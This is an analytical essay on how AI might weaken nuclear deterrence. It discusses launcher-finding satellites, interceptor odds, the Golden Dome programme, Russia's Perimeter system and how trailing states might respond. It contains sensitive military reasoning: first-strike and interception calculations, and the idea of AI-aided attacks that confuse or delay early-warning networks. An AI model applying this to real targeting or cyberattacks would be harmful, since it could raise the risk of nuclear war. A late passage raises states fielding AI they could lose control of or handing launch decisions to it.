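The sensors still have to see the launchers. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that satellites with ordinary cameras can usefully observe land only about 30% of the time, because of darkness and cloud. They checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once for just 64 hours.

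Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Drawing on a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study, Fetter and Sankaran put the number needed to watch an area 75% of the time in enough detail at 88, at about $1 billion each. A modern commercial radar satellite costs only $5 million to $10 million but surveys about a hundredth as much ground. By that ratio, 8,800 small satellites could replace the 88 large ones for $44 billion to $88 billion. A fleet of that size would be expensive but is no longer implausible, since SpaceX already had more than 5,800 communication satellites in orbit by April 2024.

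An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation entirely has to find every launcher. If a system has a 95% chance of finding each of 100 launchers, the chance that it finds all of them is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

To have a 90% chance of finding all the launchers, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of finding each one. This assumes that the searches succeed or fail independently. If they don't, the attacker may have a better chance of finding them all, but one hiding method that works could also save many launchers at once.

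Submarines are even harder to find, because seawater blocks radar and most other signals. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that radar satellites could detect the wakes submarines leave on the surface, that lasers could detect the boats themselves down to 200 metres in clear weather, and that underwater drones could then follow them. Fetter and Sankaran give a strong reason to doubt that satellites could find the wakes. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite could measure only if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves, so an algorithm could not find it this way.

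Pimpale's argument therefore rests mainly on the lasers and drones. Winter-Levy replies that today's drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position. AI could speed up the engineering that might fix this, but covering an ocean would still take an enormous number of drones. The Cold War gives a lagging state a better reason to worry, because the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol without any machine learning.

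### Protecting and disrupting command networks

A nuclear command network carries warnings to a country's leaders and their orders to its forces. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links. Much of a command network is software, so AI that finds software flaws could affect the network more directly than it affects a submarine.

Pimpale cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that has proved good at finding such flaws. He thinks an attacker could use AI to confuse or delay a rival's early warning, though probably not to take it over. Even a short delay would matter, because a submarine missile on a low trajectory can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and missiles in silos may never launch if the order comes late.

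The defender can use the same tools to find and repair its own flaws. Launching many small satellites would also make communications much harder to cut. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that with 30,000 of them in orbit, about two dozen would be well above the horizon anywhere on Earth. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and could probably survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew their exact location.

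An attacker also can't rehearse against the real command network, because a rival that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a war. Cutting the network might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and Russia has Perimeter, a system designed to transmit launch orders if its leaders have been killed. Outsiders know very little about the flaws in these networks, so the effect of AI is harder to estimate here than for any other part of the defence.

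### The calculation with better inputs

The earlier calculation assumed that each interceptor had a 0.56 chance of a hit and that the defender fired four at every warhead. Suppose that AI raises the chance to 0.8. Two shots then do the work of four:

(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

About 4% of the engaged warheads still get through, but the 44 interceptors in service could engage 22 warheads instead of 11. The example also assumes that better searching would leave Russia with 40 warheads after an American first strike, instead of 75. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much AI would improve interception or searching. The table shows the average number of warheads that would arrive.

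| Assumptions | 44 interceptors | 400 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 75 survive, four shots at 0.56 | about 64 | 2.8 |
| Better interceptors: 75 survive, two shots at 0.8 | about 54 | 3.0 |
| Better search: 40 survive, four shots at 0.56 | about 29 | 1.5 |
| Both improvements | about 19 | 1.6 |

With 44 interceptors, better searching prevents 35 explosions, while better interceptors prevent only 10. A rival should therefore worry at least as much about American satellites and image analysis as about American interceptors. Neither improvement matters much against an intact Russian arsenal, since 1,479 of 1,500 warheads would still get past the 44 improved interceptors.

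The column for 400 interceptors hardly changes, but only because the defender leaves most of them unused. Two shots at each of 75 warheads take 150 interceptors. If the defender fires five at each warhead instead, the average number that arrive is

75 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.02

The chance that at least one warhead lands then falls from 94% in the original example to about 2%. On paper, a modest improvement in accuracy makes a plainly unreliable defence good enough that a reckless president might rely on it.

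As before, a shared fault would undo this result. The same one-in-ten chance of a fault raises the average from 0.02 to 7.5, and extra interceptors would not reduce it. AI could make shared faults more likely, because every interceptor would depend on the same software, and a classifier that misclassifies one warhead as a decoy will probably misclassify others of that type. Software also can't make up for a failed thruster or battery, so AI alone might not raise the hit rate to 0.8.

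### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 asked for a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those from Russia and China, but the programme's first goal is much narrower. On 17 September 2026 its head, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, said that the priority was to stop an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on American leaders, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon plans to link existing systems for this purpose by 2028, then add new technologies such as lasers and better sensors in a second stage due by 2035.

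Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command and control. Guetlein has said that people could approve every decision in peacetime, but that the system could move towards "more and more automation" as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, explain that a large attack would leave no time for a human decision on each shot. They support Golden Dome, but they think the software that chooses targets is its hardest problem and gets too little attention.

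The software seems to be further along than the new weapons. An American general said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that the first large tests were meant to check software and new links between sensors and weapons. Twelve contractors working on space-based interceptors had passed ground tests by August. In the next round, which begins in 2027, they have to launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting a missile.

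Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, whereas CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would do roughly what the executive order described. About 60% of CBO's total pays for interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* notes that the 7,800 interceptors in CBO's design could engage only ten missiles at once, since most would be out of position. Air resistance would pull them out of orbit within about five years, so the United States would have to keep replacing them. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) puts the cost of these interceptors at about $730 billion, or $73 billion for each missile they could engage at once.

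Guetlein says that outside estimates simply multiply the cost of old systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Tom Karako of CSIS told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume how many space interceptors the system needs, and of what kind. He is right, but this is partly because the Pentagon refused to brief CBO, according to a CBO official on 19 August. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, whose own estimate is $3.6 trillion, concludes in Responsible Statecraft that the gap can only mean the government is not building what the order described, and Guetlein's speech in September supports him.

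Money is also running short. The programme had committed 90% of its funding by August (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026). Guetlein warned that month that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). Trump has asked for another $18 billion through a separate budget bill, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that it was unlikely to pass.

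Even the narrower goal may be out of reach. Lamb and Grego write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades without showing that it could stop a single missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. They cite an estimate that a limited Russian or Chinese strike meant to coerce the United States might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. The 44 existing interceptors could engage 22 of those warheads if they were as good as the interceptors in the revised calculation.

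### Could AI end mutual vulnerability?

The modern debate began before the recent progress in AI. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that computers were already undermining the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and hiding them. In 1985 an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Press put the chance today at about 90%. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, 166 would have survived in 1985 and only two would now:

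200 × 0.91² ≈ 166 and 200 × 0.1² = 2

This assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. It also makes hiding more important, which is why the debate has turned to submarines and mobile launchers. In an exchange published as *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The objection is fair, but it should do little to reassure countries with fewer or noisier submarines.

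*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes much further, suggesting that AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work could reveal submarines throughout the oceans, locate every mobile launcher or produce a missile defence that removes a rival's ability to strike back. It offers no design for any of these, but argues that such an AI would speed up all military invention, so today's engineering limits are a poor guide to what it could achieve.

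Pimpale gives the most concrete account of how AI might produce such a defence. He argues that mutual vulnerability has lasted more because of cost than because of physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defender gains the cost advantage. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, because much of the expense is engineering, testing and paperwork.

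His own evidence suggests a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies he examined, research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending, and production for the rest. Suppose that AI removes 90% of the first part and half of the second. At the company that spends more on production, the remaining cost is

(49% × 0.1) + (51% × 0.5) ≈ 30%

That makes its rockets about three times cheaper, and by the same calculation the other company's become four to five times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would have to cut the cost of factories and parts almost as sharply as the cost of engineering. Pimpale thinks the cost of some parts could fall that far, since a device that satellites use to find their direction can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars of hardware. Even with a tenfold saving, CBO's space interceptors would cost $7 billion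 for each missile they could engage, far more than the missile itself.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI advances faster than rivals can adapt. Missile defences take years to build, and a rival can see them coming. A government would also need time to test a new capability and trust it enough to act, and it could never rehearse a disarming strike. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. If AI improved very suddenly, however, the period before rivals adjusted could be dangerous.

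Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains his view that AI could make military deception so effective that it becomes a "fog of war machine", and that deterrence would survive because no attacker could be sure of what it saw. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but list the machine among their destabilising weapons, since it could also conceal an attack. These views are compatible, because deception protects a state that is hiding its missiles but can also stop that state from seeing an attack coming.

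The disagreement is partly about how complete a success has to be. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would be pointless because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States, which implies that AI would have to be nearly perfect to matter. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. On that view, every improvement in the table above is worth having, and a rival has reason to fear each one.

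AI seems likely to threaten small arsenals long before it threatens Russia's. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate that North Korea may soon be able to fire 20 intercontinental missiles with several warheads each. A defence that could engage 36 warheads might stop many of those warheads, especially if the United States had found some of the launchers first. Russia would still have hundreds of warheads at sea and on the move.

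### Why a claimed edge can provoke a reaction

A rival may react to an AI-enabled defence before it works, because software is hard to judge from outside. Analysts can count silos and interceptors in satellite photographs, but they can't measure a classifier's accuracy that way. In the examples above, the same 44 interceptors can engage 11, 22 or 36 warheads, depending on how reliably they hit and how quickly the software works. All three cases would look the same in a photograph, so a Russian or Chinese planner would probably plan for 36.

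The owner of the defence may be tempted to exaggerate how well it works. Its generals have to persuade Congress to pay for it, and its leaders may hope that a reputation for invulnerability will deter an attack. Russia and China also hear the claims meant for American voters. If the owner later wanted to reassure its rivals, it would have to reveal how the software works, which would help them defeat it.

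*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the dangers of an international race to build human-level AI, warns that a rival could undermine deterrence merely by seeming able to locate nuclear weapons. Pimpale likewise expects governments to react well before anyone completes the systems they fear, by enlarging their arsenals and relying more on launching at the first warning of an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a government may think it must act while it still can, perhaps by sabotaging the rival's AI projects.

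AI capabilities can change greatly in a year, so waiting is risky for a trailing state whose response may take as long to build as Burevestnik did. It might still react slowly, as Soviet leaders did to Reagan's missile defence plan. Soviet scientists could judge that plan's weapons from the physics of lasers and their own failed experiments, but a trailing state will find it much harder to judge an AI system that it has never seen and can't build.

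## How might trailing states answer an AI-enabled defence, and how dangerous would that be?

No country has built an AI-enabled defence that could stop a large nuclear attack, so any forecast of how rivals would react is an inference from their answers to older defences. The kinds of answer carry over well. A trailing state could use routes that the defence does not watch, build more missiles, mislead the sensors, threaten the networks behind the interceptors, make its own retaliation faster or more automatic, or bargain. (It might also consider biological weapons, smuggled warheads or attacks on cables and satellites.)

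The table gives a rough judgement of how each answer would change the risk of war, in the same four ways as Russia's weapons.

| Response | Certainty of retaliation | Pressure to act early | Arms race | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatched routes | Rises until the defence covers the route | Little change if leaders can recall the weapon | Moderate | Many, if the propulsion is new |
| Larger numbers | Rises steeply once warheads outnumber interceptors | Falls if the missiles can survive a strike | Severe | A few more |
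| Deception | Rises, but the owner can't tell how much | Could go either way | Moderate | Mostly misread signals |
| Threats to networks | Rises only if the state attacks early | Rises sharply | Severe | Moderate |
| Faster or automatic launch | Rises a lot | Depends on whether leaders trust the system | Slight | The worst of all |
| Bargaining | Rises if the limits hold | Falls | Falls | None |

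### New routes, larger numbers and deception

Russia has gone furthest in looking for unwatched routes, but AI could shorten the useful life of weapons like Poseidon and Burevestnik. With software that combined readings from existing sonar, aircraft and radars, a defender might begin to watch a new route within months. It would still need something that could hit the weapon, which might take years. Better software wouldn't enable the interceptors in Alaska to hit a torpedo, for example. The trailing state would probably learn late that its route was no longer safe, because its rival has no reason to announce it.

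More missiles are a simpler answer, and China is already building them, for whatever reason. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, put it on course to go from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. To see what numbers can do, take a defence with 400 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of a hit, that spreads its shots as evenly as it can. The average number of warheads that land is

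- if 100 arrive: 100 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.2
- if 200 arrive: 200 × 0.2² = 8
- if 300 arrive: (100 × 0.2²) + (200 × 0.2) = 44

Tripling the attack multiplies the damage by more than 200. This gives a state with too few missiles a strong reason to build more, and gives the defender an equally strong reason to respond with more interceptors. The extra missiles are less dangerous in a crisis if they can survive a first strike, because their owner can then wait before launching them.

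Deception costs less than building exotic weapons. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, points out in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that American analysts already rely on machine learning to sort satellite images, because there are too many for people to examine. Much American targeting starts from these images, so a state that hides its launchers is already hiding them partly from software.

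The state can't test its deception against the rival's classified software. If it is too pessimistic about whether the deception works, it will go on arming when it is already safe. Deception also undermines treaties. American and Russian limits on long-range missiles have always depended on counting, which is impossible when a country makes its real and false launchers indistinguishable.

Soviet plans to attack SDI satellites are a precedent for threatening the defence's own networks, and Schwartz and Horowitz list a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon among the systems Russia is developing now. Such a threat protects retaliation only if the state carries it out before the interceptors stop its missiles, which makes it dangerous in a crisis. The networks that guide a defence may also be used to warn of attack and carry orders, so a government that lost them during a conventional war could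 easily think a nuclear strike was next.

### Perimeter

A government can also respond without building any new weapon. It can decide to launch as soon as it detects an attack, let officers launch without further approval, or let a machine send the order. Participants at the specialists' meeting heard that AI could push states towards these choices. If an attacker can find weapons that were once hidden, the state that owns them may feel it must launch them before they are destroyed.

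Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, is the main precedent for a machine that sends the launch order. Soviet engineers devised it in the 1970s so that killing the country's leaders would not prevent retaliation. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed the main details.

In a crisis, the General Staff activates the system by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station's equipment then monitors its link to the General Staff and checks for signs of nuclear explosions nearby. If the link breaks and the equipment detects explosions, it assembles a launch order and sends it up to 600 miles (almost 1,000 kilometres) to rockets that carry radio transmitters. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order,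 and the missiles below fire without any action by their crews.

The Soviet Union rehearsed this on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated the station near Moscow, which sent the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

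Accounts differ on whether a person had to approve the launch. The sharpest contradiction is between two interviews in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which a contractor produced for the Pentagon. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines that there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines it "was never realized". Surikov said the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

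Blair describes a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" at the radio station. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who investigated the system for *Wired*, told NPR in 2009 that the authority to launch passes to a junior officer in a bunker. The 1984 flights prove that the rockets could relay an order, but people had started that test. It seems likely that a launch still required somebody to act. Korobushin was describing the system to an American, and had good reason to make it sound unstoppable. But a person who follows a procedure when a light comes on offers much less protection than one who is free to refuse, and it is unclear from these accounts whether the crew would be free to refuse.

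They do agree that Perimeter needs people to switch it on. Korobushin said it stays off except in a crisis. *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010) summarises another interview from the same project, in which the Communist Party official Vitalii Kataev said the leaders must first lift a block. He also described a second use, in which the leaders fire the command rockets themselves because an attack is on its way and there is no time for the normal procedure.

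### Did Perimeter make war less likely?

Thompson thinks that it did. In his view, its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders, who might otherwise have launched on a false warning. Korobushin's figures show how little time they had. Satellites could detect a missile launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. The order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed a minute to get ready:

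14 min − 13 s − 60 s ≈ 12 min 47 s

If the leaders trusted Perimeter, they could let those minutes pass and see whether anything exploded.

Nobody has the numbers needed to judge whether Perimeter makes a crisis safer. In a hypothetical crisis with a 1% chance of a convincing false alarm, if frightened leaders would launch on such an alarm one time in ten, the chance of war by mistake is 0.1%. If Perimeter made them patient enough to launch only one time in fifty, the chance would fall to 0.02%. The system would make that crisis safer only if its own chance of firing by mistake was below 0.08%, or one in 1,250. Blair thinks the real risk is unknowable, but is sure that it rises in a crisis, the only time the system is on.

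Surikov's interview also casts doubt on Thompson's argument. Surikov said that the Soviet Union's basic posture was to strike first if war seemed certain, because the people who knew its systems best did not believe they could survive an attack and still respond. If so, Perimeter can't have reassured those people much. Korobushin, however, insisted that nobody on his side was capable of starting a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) gives him some support. In it, a general recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when his officers asked him to push a button during a 1972 exercise, and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise.

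Moscow kept Perimeter secret, although a deterrent normally works only if the enemy knows about it. Thompson suggests that Soviet officials were secretive by habit, feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and had built it mainly to calm themselves. The United States relied more on people to ensure retaliation. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the government and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

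### Who would hand the decision to AI?

Long attributes the difference between the two countries to their politics. A government with a clear line of succession and generals it trusts can delegate to people. Soviet leaders had neither, so they delegated to a machine. Long thinks a similar leader today might be tempted to build an AI model that imitates his own decisions and let it succeed him. It is an open question whether such a model would imitate his decisions at all faithfully.

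Many trailing states could fit Long's description. A North Korean law of September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether officers or machines would carry out the strike. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Russia has not, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand, so the idea is not confined to autocracies.

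AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely ever to delegate a launch decision to machines. It argues that AI will instead raise the danger by fuelling arms races, causing miscalculation and speeding up events until people make the wrong decision. The claim about delegation is probably right for most governments. But a trailing state can create a serious risk without handing over the whole decision, because a software warning that six minutes are left would strongly influence what a frightened president decides.

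AI and nuclear command already overlap in early warning. Existing American systems detect and track launches semi-automatically (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*), and AI could improve how they process and check information. Long expects AI to add only modestly to the existing risk of false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried. They cite a night in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported an American attack and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the computer was wrong. People tend to trust computers too much, so a future officer in his position might believe a false warning.

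These positions differ more in tone than in substance. Engineers can train a program to recognise launches because countries have tested thousands of missiles in view of each other's sensors, but they have no examples of nuclear wars from which it could learn when to retaliate. AI might therefore be good at helping an officer like Petrov identify a launch but useless for deciding how to respond.

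### Automation as a threat

A system that guarantees retaliation can also help its owner threaten others. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in a survey of 800 British adults in September 2023. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and would use nuclear weapons if NATO fought back with missiles or aircraft. Half read that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half read that a computer would.

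The computer made the threat more believable. Participants who read about it rated a Russian nuclear strike as about 12 percentage points more likely, and 20% of them strongly opposed fighting back, compared with 11% of the others. Still, between 42% and 47% in each group wanted to fight. Two later studies, one with 117 members of parliament, also found some support for the theory, though Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence across all three somewhat inconsistent.

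The survey probably overstates what automation would achieve in practice. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, but in 1984 American intelligence watched Perimeter work and saw nothing unusual. If rivals can't tell that the system is on, they might take the threat for a bluff. To be believed, the state would have to demonstrate the system, which would be dangerous.

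This gives a trailing state a second reason to automate. The state could present the automated system as insurance against an AI-enabled defence, then use it to shield a conventional attack on a neighbour. The neighbour's allies could not reliably tell which purpose came first.

### Would a state that flies a reactor take risks with AI?

Soon after Putin's 2018 speech, Ryan Kuhns, an analyst at the agency that maintains American warheads, asked what Burevestnik implied about Russia's approach to other technologies. Writing in a personal capacity in CSIS's *The Nuclear-powered Cruise Missile*, he noted that the United States and its allies were worrying about the side effects of AI and robotics while Russia was developing a missile that might be toxic even to test. He wondered whether Russia would also skip over the "control problem" (making sure that a very capable AI does what its makers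 intend) to gain a military advantage sooner, and whether the danger might even be part of the appeal.

Russia kept testing Burevestnik after more than a dozen failed launches and an accident that killed five people, which suggests that a trailing state might also risk using an AI it could lose control of. But such an AI could endanger the leadership itself, whereas Burevestnik's reactor endangers sailors, engineers and neighbours. Autocrats tend to be much more careful about risks to themselves. If Surikov is right, the Soviet General Staff rejected a fully automatic nuclear trigger during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

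Project Pluto suggests that a country's willingness to take such risks depends on how badly it thinks it needs the weapon. The United States also built and ran an open reactor for a cruise missile, but abandoned the project once ballistic missiles made it unnecessary. On this reading, Burevestnik suggests that any government will lower its standards when it believes its deterrent is at stake. It is weaker evidence that Russia is unusually willing to accept danger.

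Kuhns's question therefore applies more widely than he put it. A government that thinks its rival's AI is about to take away its second-strike capability would feel this pressure strongly, whether or not it had built anything like Burevestnik. The leading state could feel it too. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy that treats military use of AI as a race. Some specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slow decisions can help keep a crisis under control.

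### Where the comparison with Russia breaks down

The pace is very different. Burevestnik took some 24 years from its reported start to its long flight, and during that time American interceptors changed slowly. AI doesn't. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows exponentially, doubling in less than a year. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time. If the length doubled every six months, two years would multiply it by

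2^(24 ÷ 6) = 16

The tasks are mostly software, and no interceptor will improve sixteenfold in two years, because rockets, radars and satellites still take years to build. A defence could improve suddenly only where it runs on existing hardware, as in the analysis of satellite images. A trailing state would therefore have reason to worry first that its hidden launchers could be found, and only later that its missiles could be shot down.

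A trailing state would also find the change hard to recognise, since better software does not show up in satellite photographs. In an essay in the same collection as Long's, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that governments were confused even about the atomic bomb. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts argued about what they had found, and President Truman seems to have kept doubting that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Panda thinks news of an AI breakthrough might also spread slowly, or that there might never be a single moment when everyone notices. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists as a risk in itself the difficulty of judging how AI affects the military balance, because leaders base their choices on that judgement.

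AI may also help the trailing state, which missile defence hardly ever did. The possible benefits CNA lists include better survival of nuclear forces and more time for leaders to make decisions. Private companies lead the development of AI and sell it widely, so a state that could never copy an American interceptor might still obtain useful software for planning its patrols or checking its warnings. This should reduce the danger somewhat but won't remove it, because the leading state will usually have better data and a government can't be sure that its own software is good enough.

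The most serious difference is in how well the trailing state's existing arsenal protects it. Russia could spend two decades developing the nuclear-powered Burevestnik because its ordinary missiles protected it in the meantime. A country with a hundred warheads lacks that protection and may think it has to act at once.

### A hundred warheads and two years

We can only infer how a trailing state might respond, so the following case is invented. The state has 100 single-warhead missiles, 60 on trucks and 40 in silos. Its intelligence service reports that a much stronger rival will have an AI-enabled defence within two years. The table lists the state's options by how soon they could be ready, using the historical cases as a rough guide.

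| Ready within | Option | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Send the trucks out of their bases | The rival may take it for preparation for war |
| Days | Plan to launch as soon as sensors report an attack | A false alarm starts a war |
| Days | Let commanders launch without an order | A mistaken or disobedient officer |
| Months | A crude automatic launch system | A fault starts a war |
| Months to three years | An agreement with the rival | The rival refuses or cheats |
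| About five years | A hundred more missiles | An arms race |
| A decade or more | An exotic weapon | Accidents, and it arrives too late |

The state can't develop a new kind of weapon within the two-year deadline, and it can't add many missiles unless it already has a production line. Its remaining option is to change how it operates the missiles it has.

The next table shows how tempting these are. It assumes that the rival has 44 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of a hit, and that its first strike destroys 90% of the missiles whose location it knows. The rival also finds and destroys half of the trucks that have left their bases. If the state launches on warning, 80 missiles escape the strike.

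| What the state does | Warheads in flight | Average number that land |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything in place and waits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Sends out the trucks and waits | 34 | 5 |
| Launches on warning | 80 | 45 |
| Fires first | 100 | 65 |

If the state changes nothing, it has practically no deterrent. Sending its mobile launchers out of garrison restores some of it. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China both keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, where they are easy targets, but he also thinks satellites and image analysis could find most of them after they leave. If the rival found 70% of the launchers instead of half, only 22 warheads would survive, and on average fewer than one would land. Better AI would therefore undermine dispersal, the safest of the quick options.

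Launching on warning does far more for the state on paper, but it has to live with the policy every day. If its sensors produce one serious false alarm in ten years, and its leaders have a 5% chance of believing it, the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake is

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% a year

The policy makes the state safer only if it prevents attacks that would otherwise have more than a 0.5% chance of happening each year. A new nuclear power with few satellites might well have more false alarms than this.

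The quickest options include the riskiest ones, but sending out trucks is both fast and fairly safe, and an agreement could also be fast if both governments wanted it. The deadline is dangerous because it favours changes in orders over changes in hardware, and two of the three orders that a government can give within days make an accidental war more likely. A state in a hurry would also have to settle for a crude version of Perimeter, which took years to develop and has protected radio links.

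A government might plan to undo these measures once it had more missiles, but Perimeter is a discouraging precedent. Thompson's sources said in 2009 that it still existed, long after the Cold War that produced it had ended.

### Which limits could anyone check?

A limit on the number of interceptors is the most promising option, because it would still work however good AI became. An interceptor that destroys a warhead by colliding with it can destroy only one. If a treaty allowed 44 interceptors and a state could count on 150 surviving warheads, at least 106 would get through even if every interceptor hit. Inspectors can check the limit by visiting bases and counting silos, as they did for offensive missiles under New START.

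The treaty would have to count kill vehicles, since one rocket might carry several, and include ship-based interceptors that can reach long-range missiles. Lasers would need a separate rule because they can fire more than once. The limit would also do little for the state in the example, which has at most 34 survivors and would need a lower limit or better-protected missiles.

No similar limit would work for the software that finds hidden launchers. The satellites have many other uses, and nobody can tell from outside what an algorithm is designed to find. Some people propose limiting the computing power used to train AI, much as inspectors now account for uranium and plutonium. Panda explains that the comparison is weak because physics determines roughly how much material a bomb needs, while there is no known amount of computing power at which an AI becomes dangerous, and data and training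 methods matter as well. A program that recognises missile trucks may need much less computing power than a leading chatbot.

Promises to keep people in control of launches are easier to make than to check. Long calls them the "lowest-hanging fruit". Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle into working safeguards, and Jill Hruby, a former head of the agency that maintains American warheads, favours a ban on fully autonomous nuclear systems until people understand the technology better. But no government will let foreigners examine its launch software, and even if one did, it could change the software after they left. Observers can also watch a launch without detecting the automation behind it, as American intelligence did during the 1984 exercise.

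Limits on alert levels are easier to monitor but may not make a mistaken launch less likely. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argued that cutting each side's high-alert missile force to about 500 warheads would not reduce the danger from false alarms, because Russian forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike. A state stops relying on quick launches when it believes its weapons would survive such a strike.

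Governments can also make themselves safer without any agreement. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear state to check how AI might cause its own systems to fail. These reviews need no foreign inspectors, and a country benefits from fixing a fault in its warning software even if its rivals never check theirs.
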